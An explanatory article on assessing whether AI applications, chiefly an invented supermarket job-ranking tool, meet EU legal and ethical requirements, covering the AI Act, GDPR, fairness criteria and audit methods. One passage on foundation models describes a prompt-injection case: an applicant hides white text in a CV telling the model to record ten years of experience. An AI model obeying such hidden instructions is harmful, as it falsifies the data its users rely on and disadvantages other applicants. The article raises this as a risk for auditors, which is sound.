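# Verifying that an AI application meets the ethical and legal conditions of its use

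## What it means to verify that an AI application is trustworthy

An AI application is software that does a particular job using a trained model and the ordinary programs and working procedures around it. Verifying that it is trustworthy means gathering evidence to reach a justified finding on whether it meets the legal and ethical requirements for its use, and whether it works safely and reliably enough for that use. Developers verify an application before they release it, customers before they buy it, and outside auditors when a law or contract requires an independent opinion. Much of the European vocabulary for this work dates from 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

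### No answer without a use

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, uses two examples to show that quality criteria depend heavily on where an AI application is used. One application flags dents in photographs of car bodies on a production line, and the other reads job applications and sorts the applicants.

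Suppose one AI system checks photographs of car doors for dents, another screens job applications, and each is right a hypothetical 97 times out of 100. In the factory, a missed dent means paying for a repair. An inspector can recheck the doubtful cases, and the manufacturer can use its repair bills to work out whether 97% accuracy is good enough. In hiring, accuracy is only a small part of what matters. The mistakes may mainly affect women or people with foreign surnames, and rejected applicants may never learn that software contributed to the decision. Unlike the photographs of car doors, the applications are also full of personal data.

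An assessor can judge whether an AI application is trustworthy only once its use is specified. This application context includes the task, the setting, the users and the people whom the results affect. It also determines which aspects of the application need the closest examination. Poretschkin, in *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, gives the example of software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance. Fairness matters little there because the software is unlikely to discriminate against anyone, but it is crucial for software that helps a bank judge creditworthiness.

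*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies a philosophical theory of artefacts to AI. On this theory, two objects with the same technical function can still be different artefacts if they operate in social settings with different norms and expectations. One can accept the practical point, that evidence from one use does not automatically count for another, without accepting the metaphysics. Some evidence may carry over, such as a finding that the software withstands a known attack, but someone has to justify this case by case.

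An invented application will serve as the worked example from here on: software that ranks job applications for a supermarket chain.

### From principles to areas for audit

The best-known European account of what trustworthiness includes comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had set up. The group put out a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and on 8 April 2019 presented the final text, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises. Trustworthy AI, on this definition, is lawful (it respects applicable laws), ethical (it respects ethical principles and values) and robust (it holds up technically, with its social environment taken into account). Seven requirements fill this out:

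- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep proper control of the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable, secure and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: this covers the quality and integrity of the data, and who may access them, as well as privacy itself.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and they get explanations suited to them.
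- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the effects on society, the environment and future generations count too.
- Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

These requirements are hard to disagree with but also hard to test. A developer who reads that unfair bias "must be avoided" does not yet know which groups to compare or how large a difference is too large. After a trial from June to December 2019, the expert group published a checklist in July 2020 that developers and users of AI can fill in themselves.

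Cremers, Englander and colleagues had already made the same complaint in *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence* in July 2019. They objected that the group's recommendations were mostly general, left out the law, in particular the differences between national legal systems, and did not turn ethical demands into something a certifier could use. The thirteen authors were computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers from Fraunhofer IAIS and the universities of Bonn and Cologne, and their white paper was the groundwork for a certification scheme in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. They divided the subject into six areas so that, as far as possible, a single kind of specialist could evaluate each one.

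| Area | What the auditor asks | In the invented supermarket example |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does the application treat everyone concerned fairly? | Do equally suitable men and women get comparable ranks? |
| Autonomy and control | Can people use it effectively and still decide for themselves? | Can a recruiter overrule the ranking, and does she ever do so? |
| Transparency | Can people understand how it works and what it decides? | Can a recruiter see which parts of an application produced its rank? |
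| Reliability | Does it work correctly, and does it cope with unusual inputs? | Does a CV in an odd layout drop to the bottom? |
| Safety and security | Does it have protection against attacks, accidents and errors? | Could an intruder alter the list, and what happens on a day when the software fails? |
| Data protection | Does it protect privacy and other sensitive information? | Can a rejected applicant have her file deleted? |

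The white paper's fifth area, "security", covers protection against both attackers and dangers from the application itself. A malicious input is a matter of reliability if the model itself can cope with it, and of security if the software around the model has to catch the failure.

Two of the seven requirements, accountability and societal and environmental well-being, have no area of their own among the six. Parts of accountability are covered elsewhere, with logs and documentation under transparency and complaints under autonomy and control. Cremers and colleagues name the environment and constitutional democracy among the interests that certification should protect, but an auditor who checks only the six areas could miss harms that affect no particular person.

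Whether the application respects social values and the law at all is a more basic question, which also comes before the six areas. Cremers and colleagues discuss a pilot of face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station, which made too many errors. They expected more time and money to fix the errors, but testing cannot settle whether such surveillance would be lawful if it worked perfectly. They therefore want developers to clarify at the design stage first whether an application is permissible, and then what limits it needs.

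### Why reading the code is not enough

An assessor can learn a lot about conventional software by reading its code. If a programmer has written a rule that rejects every applicant for a driver's job who has no driving licence, a reviewer can find that rule in the code, ask whether it is justified, and test it.

A trained model, by contrast, is a mathematical formula with millions or sometimes billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Nobody sets these by hand. A learning algorithm adjusts them until the formula's outputs fit a large set of examples, the training data. For the invented supermarket software, the examples might be past applications, each with a note of whether the chain hired the person. The finished model then calculates a score for each new application. The factors that drive the score are spread across all the parameters and aren't stated in any line of code, so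 the program that carries out the calculation would look the same whether the model ranked people sensibly or absurdly.

A second method for testing ordinary software, testing small units of a program separately and combining the results, also fails for AI applications. A neural network, the most prominent type of model today, usually has no parts that a tester can check separately, so, as Poretschkin explains, it "can only be tested as a whole". Where the possible inputs are practically unlimited, it is also very hard to tell how much of their range a test has covered.

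The remaining option is to try the model on examples and count how many it gets right. Testers set aside some examples, called test data, which are not used for training but should have the same statistical make-up as the training data. The test data must be separate because a model can do well on its training examples merely by fitting their peculiarities.

A good score on test data is real evidence, but it can mislead. Cremers and colleagues mention an image-recognition application that identified horses by a watermark in the pictures rather than by the animal's shape. If the test pictures come from the same collection, they carry the same watermark and the score stays high. Hiring data can have a similar problem. If the supermarket's managers used to prefer men, both the training data and the test data contain that preference, and a model that reproduces it will look accurate.

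The model is also only part of what needs checking. The AI component consists of the model and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The ordinary software around it has to detect and handle the component's failures. In the invented example, the AI component produces a score. Other parts of the application determine whether a recruiter sees all the applicants or only the top twenty, which may matter more to the applicant ranked twenty-first than anything in the model.

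### What counts as verification

International standards bodies have a settled vocabulary for this kind of work. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation, and verification as "confirmation of truthfulness through the provision of objective evidence" that such requirements have been fulfilled. It uses *validation* for confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An assessor of AI needs both, verification for the claim that the invented software ranked 2,000 test applications with a certain error rate, and validation for the claim that it will be good enough for next autumn's hiring. The chain depends mostly on claims of the second kind.

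Verification in the broader sense covers both and means reaching a justified finding on stated criteria. A condition, such as the legal demand not to discriminate, is usually too general to check directly, so somebody has to turn it into criteria, which are statements that this particular application can be checked against, with a threshold where possible. The finding may well be negative, and an assessor who establishes that has done the job properly. ISO/IEC state that an assessment can end by demonstrating that a product does not meet its requirements.

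For certain network designs, mathematicians can prove that the outputs will stay within given limits if someone can specify the inputs exactly. People sometimes expect this stronger form of verification, but Poretschkin judges that it is not yet practical for many applications. A proof would also not be enough on its own. For the invented supermarket model, it could establish that changing one word in a CV never moves the score by more than a certain amount, but an assessor would still have to observe recruiters to find out whether they read past the first page of the list.

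Verification assesses the application, not how far people trust it. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary that defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable manner. People may distrust an application that has this ability or trust one that lacks it. Cremers and colleagues want developers to state how far users could develop "excessive trust", so recruiters who accept every ranking without checking it would count as a problem to fix.

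Distrust can still help identify problems. Ferrario describes a hospital whose system for sorting emergency patients has gone through a month of retraining. The provider insists that it is the same system, and its accuracy is stable, but some clinicians no longer trust it. They have noticed that its explanations for different patients have become alike, and so useless for talking to families. Their distrust does not prove that the system is unfit, but it points to a change that could not be seen in the accuracy figure.

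### What the assessor examines

An assessor can examine the product, the process that made it, or the organisation behind it. For the hypothetical ranking software, examining the product means running it on test applications and trying to break it. Examining the process means checking how the developers chose their data, who approved the release and what they do with complaints. Examining the organisation means checking whether the company has clear responsibilities, trained staff and a routine for handling risks, whatever it sells.

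Assessing the process assumes, as Poretschkin and colleagues spell out, that good processes lead to good applications. This is reasonable, but careful people can still build a model that discriminates. A product test gives direct evidence about one version at one time, but very little about whether anyone will check the next version. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore assess mainly the product but add some requirements for procedures, since an AI application can change once it is in operation.

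With organisations, a further difficulty is whose risks the assessment covers. In its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre observes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act is concerned with the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A biased ranking threatens the supermarket's reputation, which the chain might decide to accept, but the applicant loses a job. The difference has practical consequences. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on standards, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, do not align with the quality management system that the Act requires, and the Commission has asked for a new standard.

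### Who carries out the assessment

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. First-party assessment comes from the product's provider or the organisation being assessed. Second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product or organisation, typically a customer. Third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

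If the company that makes the hypothetical ranking software hires a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control, the result is still a first-party assessment. Consumer organisations can count as second parties because they represent users, and so can regulators who enforce consumer protection law.

An independent audit is not necessarily better than the maker's own tests. The maker has the data, the model and the people who built it, and can run tests that nobody else can, but it is judging its own work. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification. It accepts that developers should test their own models but holds that they "cannot earn trust through self-attestation". That seems right, although independence does not help much if the auditor sees only a slide deck. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), how much confidence an audit deserves depends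 partly on its scope, its methods and the auditor's access.

Sales material can easily blur the difference between who assessed a product and what they assessed. An independent body may certify a company's management system without running its software, while the company's own engineers may have tested the software thoroughly. If the supermarket chain in the invented example reads "independently certified" in a brochure, it still has to ask the supplier what the certifier examined.

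## Describing the application and finding the conditions that apply

Before testing an AI application, an assessor has to establish exactly what is being assessed and which legal and ethical conditions apply to it. Later tests cannot make up for a mistake at this stage. If the description leaves out a rule that hides low-ranked applicants, for example, or the list of conditions leaves out equal treatment law, the test results can be excellent even though the harm goes undetected.

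### The AI profile

Poretschkin and colleagues begin an outside assessment with an "AI profile", a short description that gives the assessor an overview before the detailed documentation arrives. It covers these points:

- Task: what problem the application solves, and what exactly it does.
- Inputs and outputs: what data go in, what comes out, and of what type.
- Surroundings: whether the application is part of a larger system, and how the two connect.
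- Human role: how far people operate or supervise it.
- Demands: what regulation, cost and possible harm require of it in this setting.
- Other uses: where else someone could use it, and where nobody should.
- Structure: which components it has, how they interact, what kind of model it contains, and whether the model keeps learning in operation.

A list of the excluded uses shows the assessor where testing can stop and shows customers which uses lack supporting evidence. The assessor should compare the whole profile with the sales brochure and the instructions for use, because a developer may advertise a broader tool to customers than it describes to the assessor.

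In the invented example, a software company (the provider) supplies its ranking software to a German supermarket chain (the deployer). The profile could look like this:

| Point | The invented ranking software |
|---|---|
| Task | Puts the applications for one vacancy in order of predicted suitability, for jobs at the tills, in the warehouse and in delivery |
| Inputs | The CV and the answers to an online form, but no photographs, video or voice recordings |
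| Outputs | A score from 0 to 100 for each application, and an ordered list |
| Surroundings | The chain's recruitment system, which collects applications and sends out invitations and rejections |
| Human role | A recruiter sees the top twenty first, can open the full list, and decides whom to invite |
| Excluded uses | Rejecting anyone without a recruiter's decision; apprenticeships, where most applicants have no work history; promoting or dismissing staff |
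| Structure | A general-purpose language model from another company turns each CV into fixed fields, and a ranking model trained on the chain's past applications calculates the score |
| Learning | None in operation; the supplier retrains the ranking model once a year |

### Where the application ends

When an AI application is part of a larger system, the assessor has to decide which components belong to the application. Poretschkin and colleagues decide this mainly by function. Their example is software that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car. The modules that check whether the model's outputs are consistent are part of the application because they help to detect pedestrians. The car's route-planning software has a different function, so it is not part of the application.

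If the assessor left out the consistency checks, the assessment would count errors against the detector even though the checks catch them before they do any damage. Including route planning would expand the assessment to the whole car. Somebody still has to assess the route planner, though, because detecting a pedestrian doesn't prevent a collision if the car fails to brake.

In the invented example, the AI application includes the language model that reads the CVs, the ranking model and the rule that shows the top twenty applicants first. The recruitment system that sends the letters looks separate, but it might automatically reject everyone whose CV no recruiter has opened within two weeks. That timer and the top-twenty rule would together turn away most applicants, so the timer would also have to count as part of the AI application. An assessor can find such a rule only by following a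 job application all the way to the letter.

Poretschkin and colleagues also assume, unless they state otherwise, that an application has a single AI component. Assessors can use the catalogue to examine several components one by one, but it does not cover how they interact. This limit matters more now than when the catalogue's German version appeared in 2021. An assessor can treat the language model in the invented software as a step that prepares inputs for the ranking model, so that the software counts as having one AI component. The assessor still has to test the two models together, because the ranking model can work correctly on fields that the language model has filled in wrongly.

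### Applications built on another company's model

Many developers no longer train a model from scratch. They start from a foundation model, which is trained on very large amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. The AI Act calls this a general-purpose AI model. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) extends the Fraunhofer approach to applications built on such models.

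Mock and colleagues argue that nobody can make a foundation model safe for every conceivable use. Car engineers can describe the conditions in which a vehicle has to work and search them systematically for weak points, but Mock and colleagues consider this practically impossible for everything that people might type into a foundation model. Developers therefore compare such models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A good benchmark result is a reason to choose a model, but the application still determines the requirements, so the tests must be based on it too. For the invented software, a high score on general language tasks does not show whether the model reads a Syrian school certificate correctly.

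A developer can adapt a foundation model in several ways, and each adds something to the profile:

- Prompts are written instructions to the model. Mock and colleagues note that models react very sensitively to the wording, so the exact prompt is part of what the assessor examines. A developer who only writes prompts may need no training data, but still needs examples with known answers to test them.
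- Fine-tuning means training the model further on data from the application's own field. The assessor then needs to know which data the developer used.
- Grounding means that the application looks things up while it is running, for instance in a search engine or a company database, and adds the results to the prompt. Its answers then depend on those sources as well.

The profile should also name the version of the model, since its maker may replace it.

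The application can inherit faults from the model too. Mock and colleagues mention that the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly men when asked for a "CEO" until its maker took countermeasures. They also describe models that invent plausible reasons for their answers, repeat personal data from their training, or follow instructions an attacker has hidden in the input. In the invented example, an applicant could hide a line of white text in her CV telling the model to record ten years of experience. Mock and colleagues add that people can build such applications so quickly that quality checks may not keep up.

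The supplier of the ranking software cannot examine most of this alone, because the training data and the internal tests belong to the model's maker. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies a model for it to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its own duties. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

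If a company turns someone else's finished system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, report known limitations and allow targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Makers of general chatbots have an obvious reason to specify this. The company would then have all the duties of a provider and no right to this help.

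Agents are harder still to describe because they pick some of their inputs while running, rather than using only inputs that the developer chose in advance. Mock and colleagues explain that the model writes a request to another program, the surrounding software recognises the request and carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. The request may be a search, but it may also be an action such as sending an email. An agent's profile must therefore list every tool and account that the agent can use, what it may change there, and which actions wait for a person's approval. If the invented software could look up applicants on social media, it would bring in data that no applicant had submitted, and this would change the conditions on privacy and fairness.

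Official assessment categories have begun to distinguish generative from agentic AI. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added a list of technologies to the AI Act that member states use to specify what each notified body is competent to assess. Generative systems, including those based on general-purpose models, have one code, while agentic AI comes under another, for "other emerging AI technologies". An assessor who is competent in one should therefore not be assumed to be competent in the other.

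### How the AI Act classifies a system by its use

The assessor can then use the description to look for the legal conditions. The AI Act bans a few practices outright, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. Most of the Act's detailed requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that a system that is not classified as high-risk can go on sale without any conformity assessment.

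A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs outside assessment under product law, as many medical devices do. Otherwise, its classification depends on whether the Act's Annex III lists its use. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within employment, point 4(a) names systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that analyse and filter job applications. Because the list is defined by use, a system that applied the same ranking technique to holiday photographs would not be on it.

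The use that matters is the system's intended purpose, which a provider cannot define just by adding a sentence to its terms of service. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose also depends on instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation. If these present a system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. A provider cannot rely on a disclaimer if its own examples promote the uses that the disclaimer forbids. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

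A deployer can also change a system's purpose. If the supermarket chain had instead set up a general chatbot that nobody had classified as high-risk to rank applicants, the chain would have taken on the duties of a provider. Managers may not expect this, since they would only have written a prompt.

Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that are on the list but pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. It covers systems that

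- perform a narrow procedural task,
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished,
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment, or
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else makes.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as how well they will perform at work.

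The invented supplier could not use the exception by arguing that its software only prepares a decision for a recruiter. The software predicts how suitable each person is, which is profiling, and that alone rules out the exception. The European Commission also classifies an almost identical tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. That tool scores candidates and produces lists such as a top five, which recruiters can review and override. A separate program that only removed duplicate applications could probably use the exception. Hiring delivery drivers as freelancers would not help the chain either, since the draft guidelines also cover self-employed people and platform workers, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

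A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council have shortened the registration form but kept both duties. An assessor can therefore ask for the written reasons when a provider claims that a listed system is not high-risk, and should be suspicious if there are none.

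### Duties from other laws

A system that is not high-risk must still obey the rest of the law, and a high-risk system that meets every requirement of the AI Act can still be illegal under other laws. The European Commission likewise says that a use listed as an example in its guidelines is not necessarily lawful.

Data protection law applies as soon as an application handles information about identifiable people. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the chain needs a legal basis for using applicants' data, may use only the data necessary for its purpose, and must tell applicants what it does with the data. It also needs a data protection impact assessment because it systematically evaluates people by automated means and bases important decisions on the results. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, and these restrictions can still apply when a recruiter is involved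 at the end of the process. In a December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. How recruiters use the list therefore affects which legal conditions apply.

Poretschkin and colleagues start with the groups protected by Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, which are defined by nationality or ethnic origin, gender, religion or ideology, disability, age and sexual identity. They want the developer to add any other group that might be at risk in the specific setting, and to record which differences in treatment are acceptable and why. In their example, an insurer may have grounds to charge by age if age is related to expected cost, but charging men and women different premiums for car insurance is undesirable.

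The law also covers indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. The invented software does not receive the applicant's gender as a field, but if it marks people down for a three-year gap in employment, it may mainly mark down mothers. The assessor should go through the inputs in the profile one at a time and ask which groups each could stand in for.

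Sector law depends on the application, and an assessor is most likely to need a specialist for this part. It would include the law on medical devices for a diagnostic tool, and on banking supervision for credit scoring. For the chain, it is mainly employment law. A German works council, which represents the employees, must approve guidelines for selecting staff, and since 2021 the statute has stated that this also applies when AI is used to draw them up. A supplier in another country could easily miss this condition.

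### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act also requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. It starts on 2 December 2027.

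The deployer has to describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It then sets out the specific harms those people could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

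The provider has few of these facts. It knows how the model performs and what its limits are, and the deployer is supposed to use that information. But the provider assesses its system for an intended purpose that many customers share, while the harm may come from what one customer does with it. Suppose a city hospital buys the invented ranking software to hire nurses. The provider cannot know that the hospital has one recruiter for 900 applications, or that many of its applicants trained abroad. The Act lets a deployer rely on an existing assessment in similar cases, even one by the provider, but the deployer still has to judge whether its case is similar and update whatever no longer fits.

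A change from the European Parliament and Council should reduce the paperwork by letting deployers refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already answers a question. The questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office has to produce for deployers must allow for this. But a data protection assessment centres on the use of personal data, so deployers who copy too much of it may overlook other rights.

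There is no agreed way to measure an impact on a right. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports on a method the Commission issued for EU-funded AI researchers. The researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Deployers could sensibly adopt the ban on averaging, since strong privacy protection does not help an applicant whom the software rejects because of her age.

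Article 27 does not bind the supermarket chain, because it is a private company that does not provide a public service. The city hospital would have to carry out the assessment for the same software. The chain could work through the same questions voluntarily, and its applicants have as much at stake as the hospital's.

### Conditions that the law does not contain

Some harms are legal. A chain may lawfully buy software that, after a few years, leaves its recruiters unable to judge a job application by themselves, or that gives rejected applicants no clue about what to improve. Finding the conditions that would prevent such harms takes more than reading statutes. Two methods are common in Europe. In one, the organisation answers a list of questions itself, and in the other, it brings in outsiders.

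The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) is a checklist that the EU's expert group published in July 2020. Poretschkin and colleagues point to it as a questionnaire that covers a broader range than their own profile. It turns the group's seven requirements into questions, which the group recommends that a mixed team answer, including developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. Many of the questions concern matters that a technical team might not raise, such as whether users could come to rely on the system too much, whether employees could lose skills, and whether the organisation has consulted the workers whom the system affects.

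ALTAI is free and quick to complete, so it makes a good first step. Its weakness is that the organisation assesses itself and nobody checks the answers. After a ten-minute conversation about unfair bias, a team can truthfully answer that it has considered the risk. The questions also have no thresholds. An assessor should therefore treat a completed list as a source of possible conditions, not as evidence that the application meets them.

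Z-Inspection, which Roberto Zicari and colleagues described in 2021, takes more work and has three phases. In the set-up phase, a team from different disciplines checks its members for conflicts of interest, agrees on the boundaries of the assessment and collects information from the people responsible for the system. In the assessment phase, the team works through realistic situations in which people use the system and describes in its own words what could go wrong. It then matches these issues to the EU's seven requirements. This order helps because a team that starts from the requirements tends to find only issues that fit them. In the last phase, the team discusses conflicts between values and makes recommendations.

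In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021), Zicari and colleagues applied the process to software in Copenhagen that monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. The team consisted of philosophers, policy makers, social scientists, and technical, legal and medical experts.

In a study of past calls, the software recognised about 84% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised about 73%. A randomised trial then tested whether the alerts helped. Among calls in which the software suspected a cardiac arrest, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93% of the real cases, compared with 91% for those who did not see it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Z-Inspection team looked at why accurate software might make so little difference. One concern was that the software gave no reason for its alerts, so dispatchers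 found it hard to know when to trust them. The team also asked whether the software worked as well for callers who spoke Danish with an accent or did not speak it at all. These concerns lead to two conditions that the overall accuracy figure would not have suggested, one about explanations and one about equal performance across languages.

Critics can object that the choice of participants decides the result, because it determines, perhaps unintentionally, which harms come up. A team of cardiologists and engineers might never have thought of accents. A company that pays for an assessment has a motive to invite people who are likely to approve. Independence can also be a matter of degree. Two researchers who had run the trial of the software co-wrote the Copenhagen case. They knew more about the software than anyone else on the team, and they had a stake in the outcome.

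Every method of finding the conditions depends on who takes part, and a checklist only hides this, since somebody had to write the questions. The choice of participants can do harm, but the assessor can limit that harm. The law sets a minimum that no group of participants can vote away. Beyond that minimum, the assessor can start from the groups that the application affects, record whom the team invited and who declined, and ask each participant who is missing. Outsiders can then at least see who was left out and challenge the omission. Even so, two well-run teams may list different conditions.

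### Conditions for the invented software

A short list for the supermarket chain might look like this. The last two conditions are ethical and could have come from conversations with job-centre advisers and from ALTAI's question about skills.

| Condition | Source | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ranks lower because of gender, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual identity, either directly or through a stand-in such as a career break | Equal treatment law | Chain and supplier |
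| A recruiter with the time and authority to disagree decides on every application | GDPR and AI Act | Chain; the supplier must make it possible |
| Applicants know that software ranks them and can find out what counted | GDPR and AI Act | Chain, with information from the supplier |
| The software uses only data that matter for the job | GDPR | Chain and supplier |
| The software is accurate, robust and secure enough for hiring | AI Act | Supplier |
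| The works council has approved the way the chain selects staff | German employment law | Chain |
| Clumsy written German does not count against people applying for jobs that involve little writing | Ethical | Chain and supplier |
| Recruiters stay able to judge applications without the software | Ethical | Chain |

Some of these conditions conflict. To find out whether the software disadvantages an ethnic minority, somebody has to know which applicants belong to it, but data protection law treats ethnic origin as especially sensitive. The European Parliament and Council allow providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. Providers and deployers must also protect the data, pass them to nobody else, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The chain's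 records therefore need a separate entry for this permission, explaining why nothing less intrusive would have worked.

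## Turning a condition into a criterion that can be checked

A condition such as "nobody ranks lower because of age" does not yet specify a test. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) outlines a method for writing down such conditions and illustrates it with a platform that screens job applications. One sample requirement is that the system "must comply with EU AI Act requirements", which only restates the legal condition. Another is that a plain-language explanation must accompany each decision. A tester could check that some text always appears, but the requirement leaves open whether the text must be correct and who must understand it.

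A checkable criterion states what the tester measures, on which cases and by what method, and which results count as failure. The method can need a lot of detail. For example, for models that output probabilities, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) suggests that a standard might require calibration curves, which show whether events that the model rates as 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The standard would also require developers to report how they grouped the predictions, because two testers who group them differently can draw different curves for the same model.

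Three European methods turn a condition into a criterion that can be checked. One starts from the damage an application could do, another from ethical values, and the third from the text of the AI Act.

### Starting from possible damage

Poretschkin and colleagues first rate each of the six areas, from fairness to data protection, as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure there could cause. They borrow this step from IT-Grundschutz, a German method for securing computer systems. Damage includes injuries, broken property, non-material harm such as discrimination, and indirect losses such as harm to reputation. For fairness, the rating depends on the effect on the people concerned, and the company's own losses hardly count.

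| Fairness rating | When it applies | Examples from the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| High | The application controls access to essential services or has a wide-ranging effect on personal rights | Visas, university admission, automated lending, choice of medical treatment |
| Medium | The output relates to a person, if only loosely, but does not significantly affect personal rights | Recognising faces in social media photos, estimating age from a photo, speech recognition |
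| Low | The application uses no data that reveal gender, age, ethnic origin or similar traits, and its output does not affect anyone's options or rights | Predicting machine failures, personalised advertising |

Personalised advertising is an odd example of a low rating, because it usually relies on personal data, and a job advertisement that mostly reaches men affects women's options. An assessor should go by the definition rather than the examples. The invented software for the supermarket chain rates high on fairness by that definition, since it strongly influences who gets a job.

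The assessor drops any area rated low, which saves a lot of work. But nobody looks at a dropped area again, so it is especially important to read the written reasons for a low rating carefully.

Reliability can never be rated low, because a low rating would mean that wrong outputs do practically no harm, not even financially. The company could then replace the application with a program that gives random answers, and there would be no point in assessing it. The other areas also depend on a minimum of reliability, because it makes little sense to ask whether people can understand or control software that does not work.

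The rating for reliability is high if a wrong output could injure someone or cause major financial damage, and medium if the worst result is moderate financial damage, as with a route planner that wastes fuel. The rating assumes that nobody deliberately corrects the output afterwards, so the invented supplier could not argue for a medium rating by saying that recruiters would catch the mistakes.

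### From risks to criteria

For each remaining area, the assessor goes through a list of risk areas. The five for reliability cover ordinary inputs, disturbed or manipulated inputs, inputs the application was never meant to handle, estimates of uncertainty, and changes over time. The assessor decides which risks matter for this application and how serious they are. Poretschkin and colleagues note that, among programs that read handwriting, mistakes are more acceptable in one that suggests how to complete a word than in one that verifies signatures on contracts. They warn that their lists are incomplete, so the assessor also has to look for other risks.

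The developer then sets objectives, which describe when the residual risk would be acceptable, and derives criteria from them. For fairness, the developer first lists the groups at risk and the acceptable differences in treatment, and only then chooses a formal definition of fairness. This order is sensible because a developer who began with the definitions could pick one that the software already satisfies. The catalogue lists 19 such definitions, and the developer has to justify the choice and explain what happens where definitions conflict.

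The test data need criteria too. A simple method is to divide the range of expected inputs into a grid and check that every cell contains examples. For the invented software, the grid could combine the type of job with the country where the applicant went to school. If the cell for delivery drivers with Syrian certificates is empty, the overall accuracy figure is no evidence of how accurate the software is for those applicants. When an application's inputs are too varied for any grid, Poretschkin and colleagues accept an argument in words and a plan for recording new kinds of input once the application is running.

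Criteria do not have to be numerical. "A recruiter can move any applicant up the list without asking a manager" is a good criterion because a tester can try it on the recruiter's screen.

### Choosing a threshold

Poretschkin and colleagues set no thresholds, because a value that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. The developer has to define a target range for each measure and justify it for the setting.

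The BLEU score measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the wording of a machine translation matches translations by people. A buyer of translation software might accept a score of at least 35 for social media posts but require at least 45 for medical letters, because a mistranslated dose can kill a patient. But BLEU counts matching words, so translating 10 milligrams as 100 hardly lowers the score. For medical letters, the buyer therefore also needs a separate criterion for numbers and drug names.

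Current practice is often the most useful starting point for a threshold. If recruiters overlook one good applicant in ten, the criterion can require the software to overlook fewer. But this comparison can build existing faults into the criterion, because software that discriminates slightly less than a prejudiced manager would pass. Where the law sets a limit, developers cannot use current practice to justify a looser one.

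The developer should set the threshold before seeing the test results. Otherwise, a developer who measures an error rate of 6% may be tempted to justify a threshold of 7% so that the application passes.

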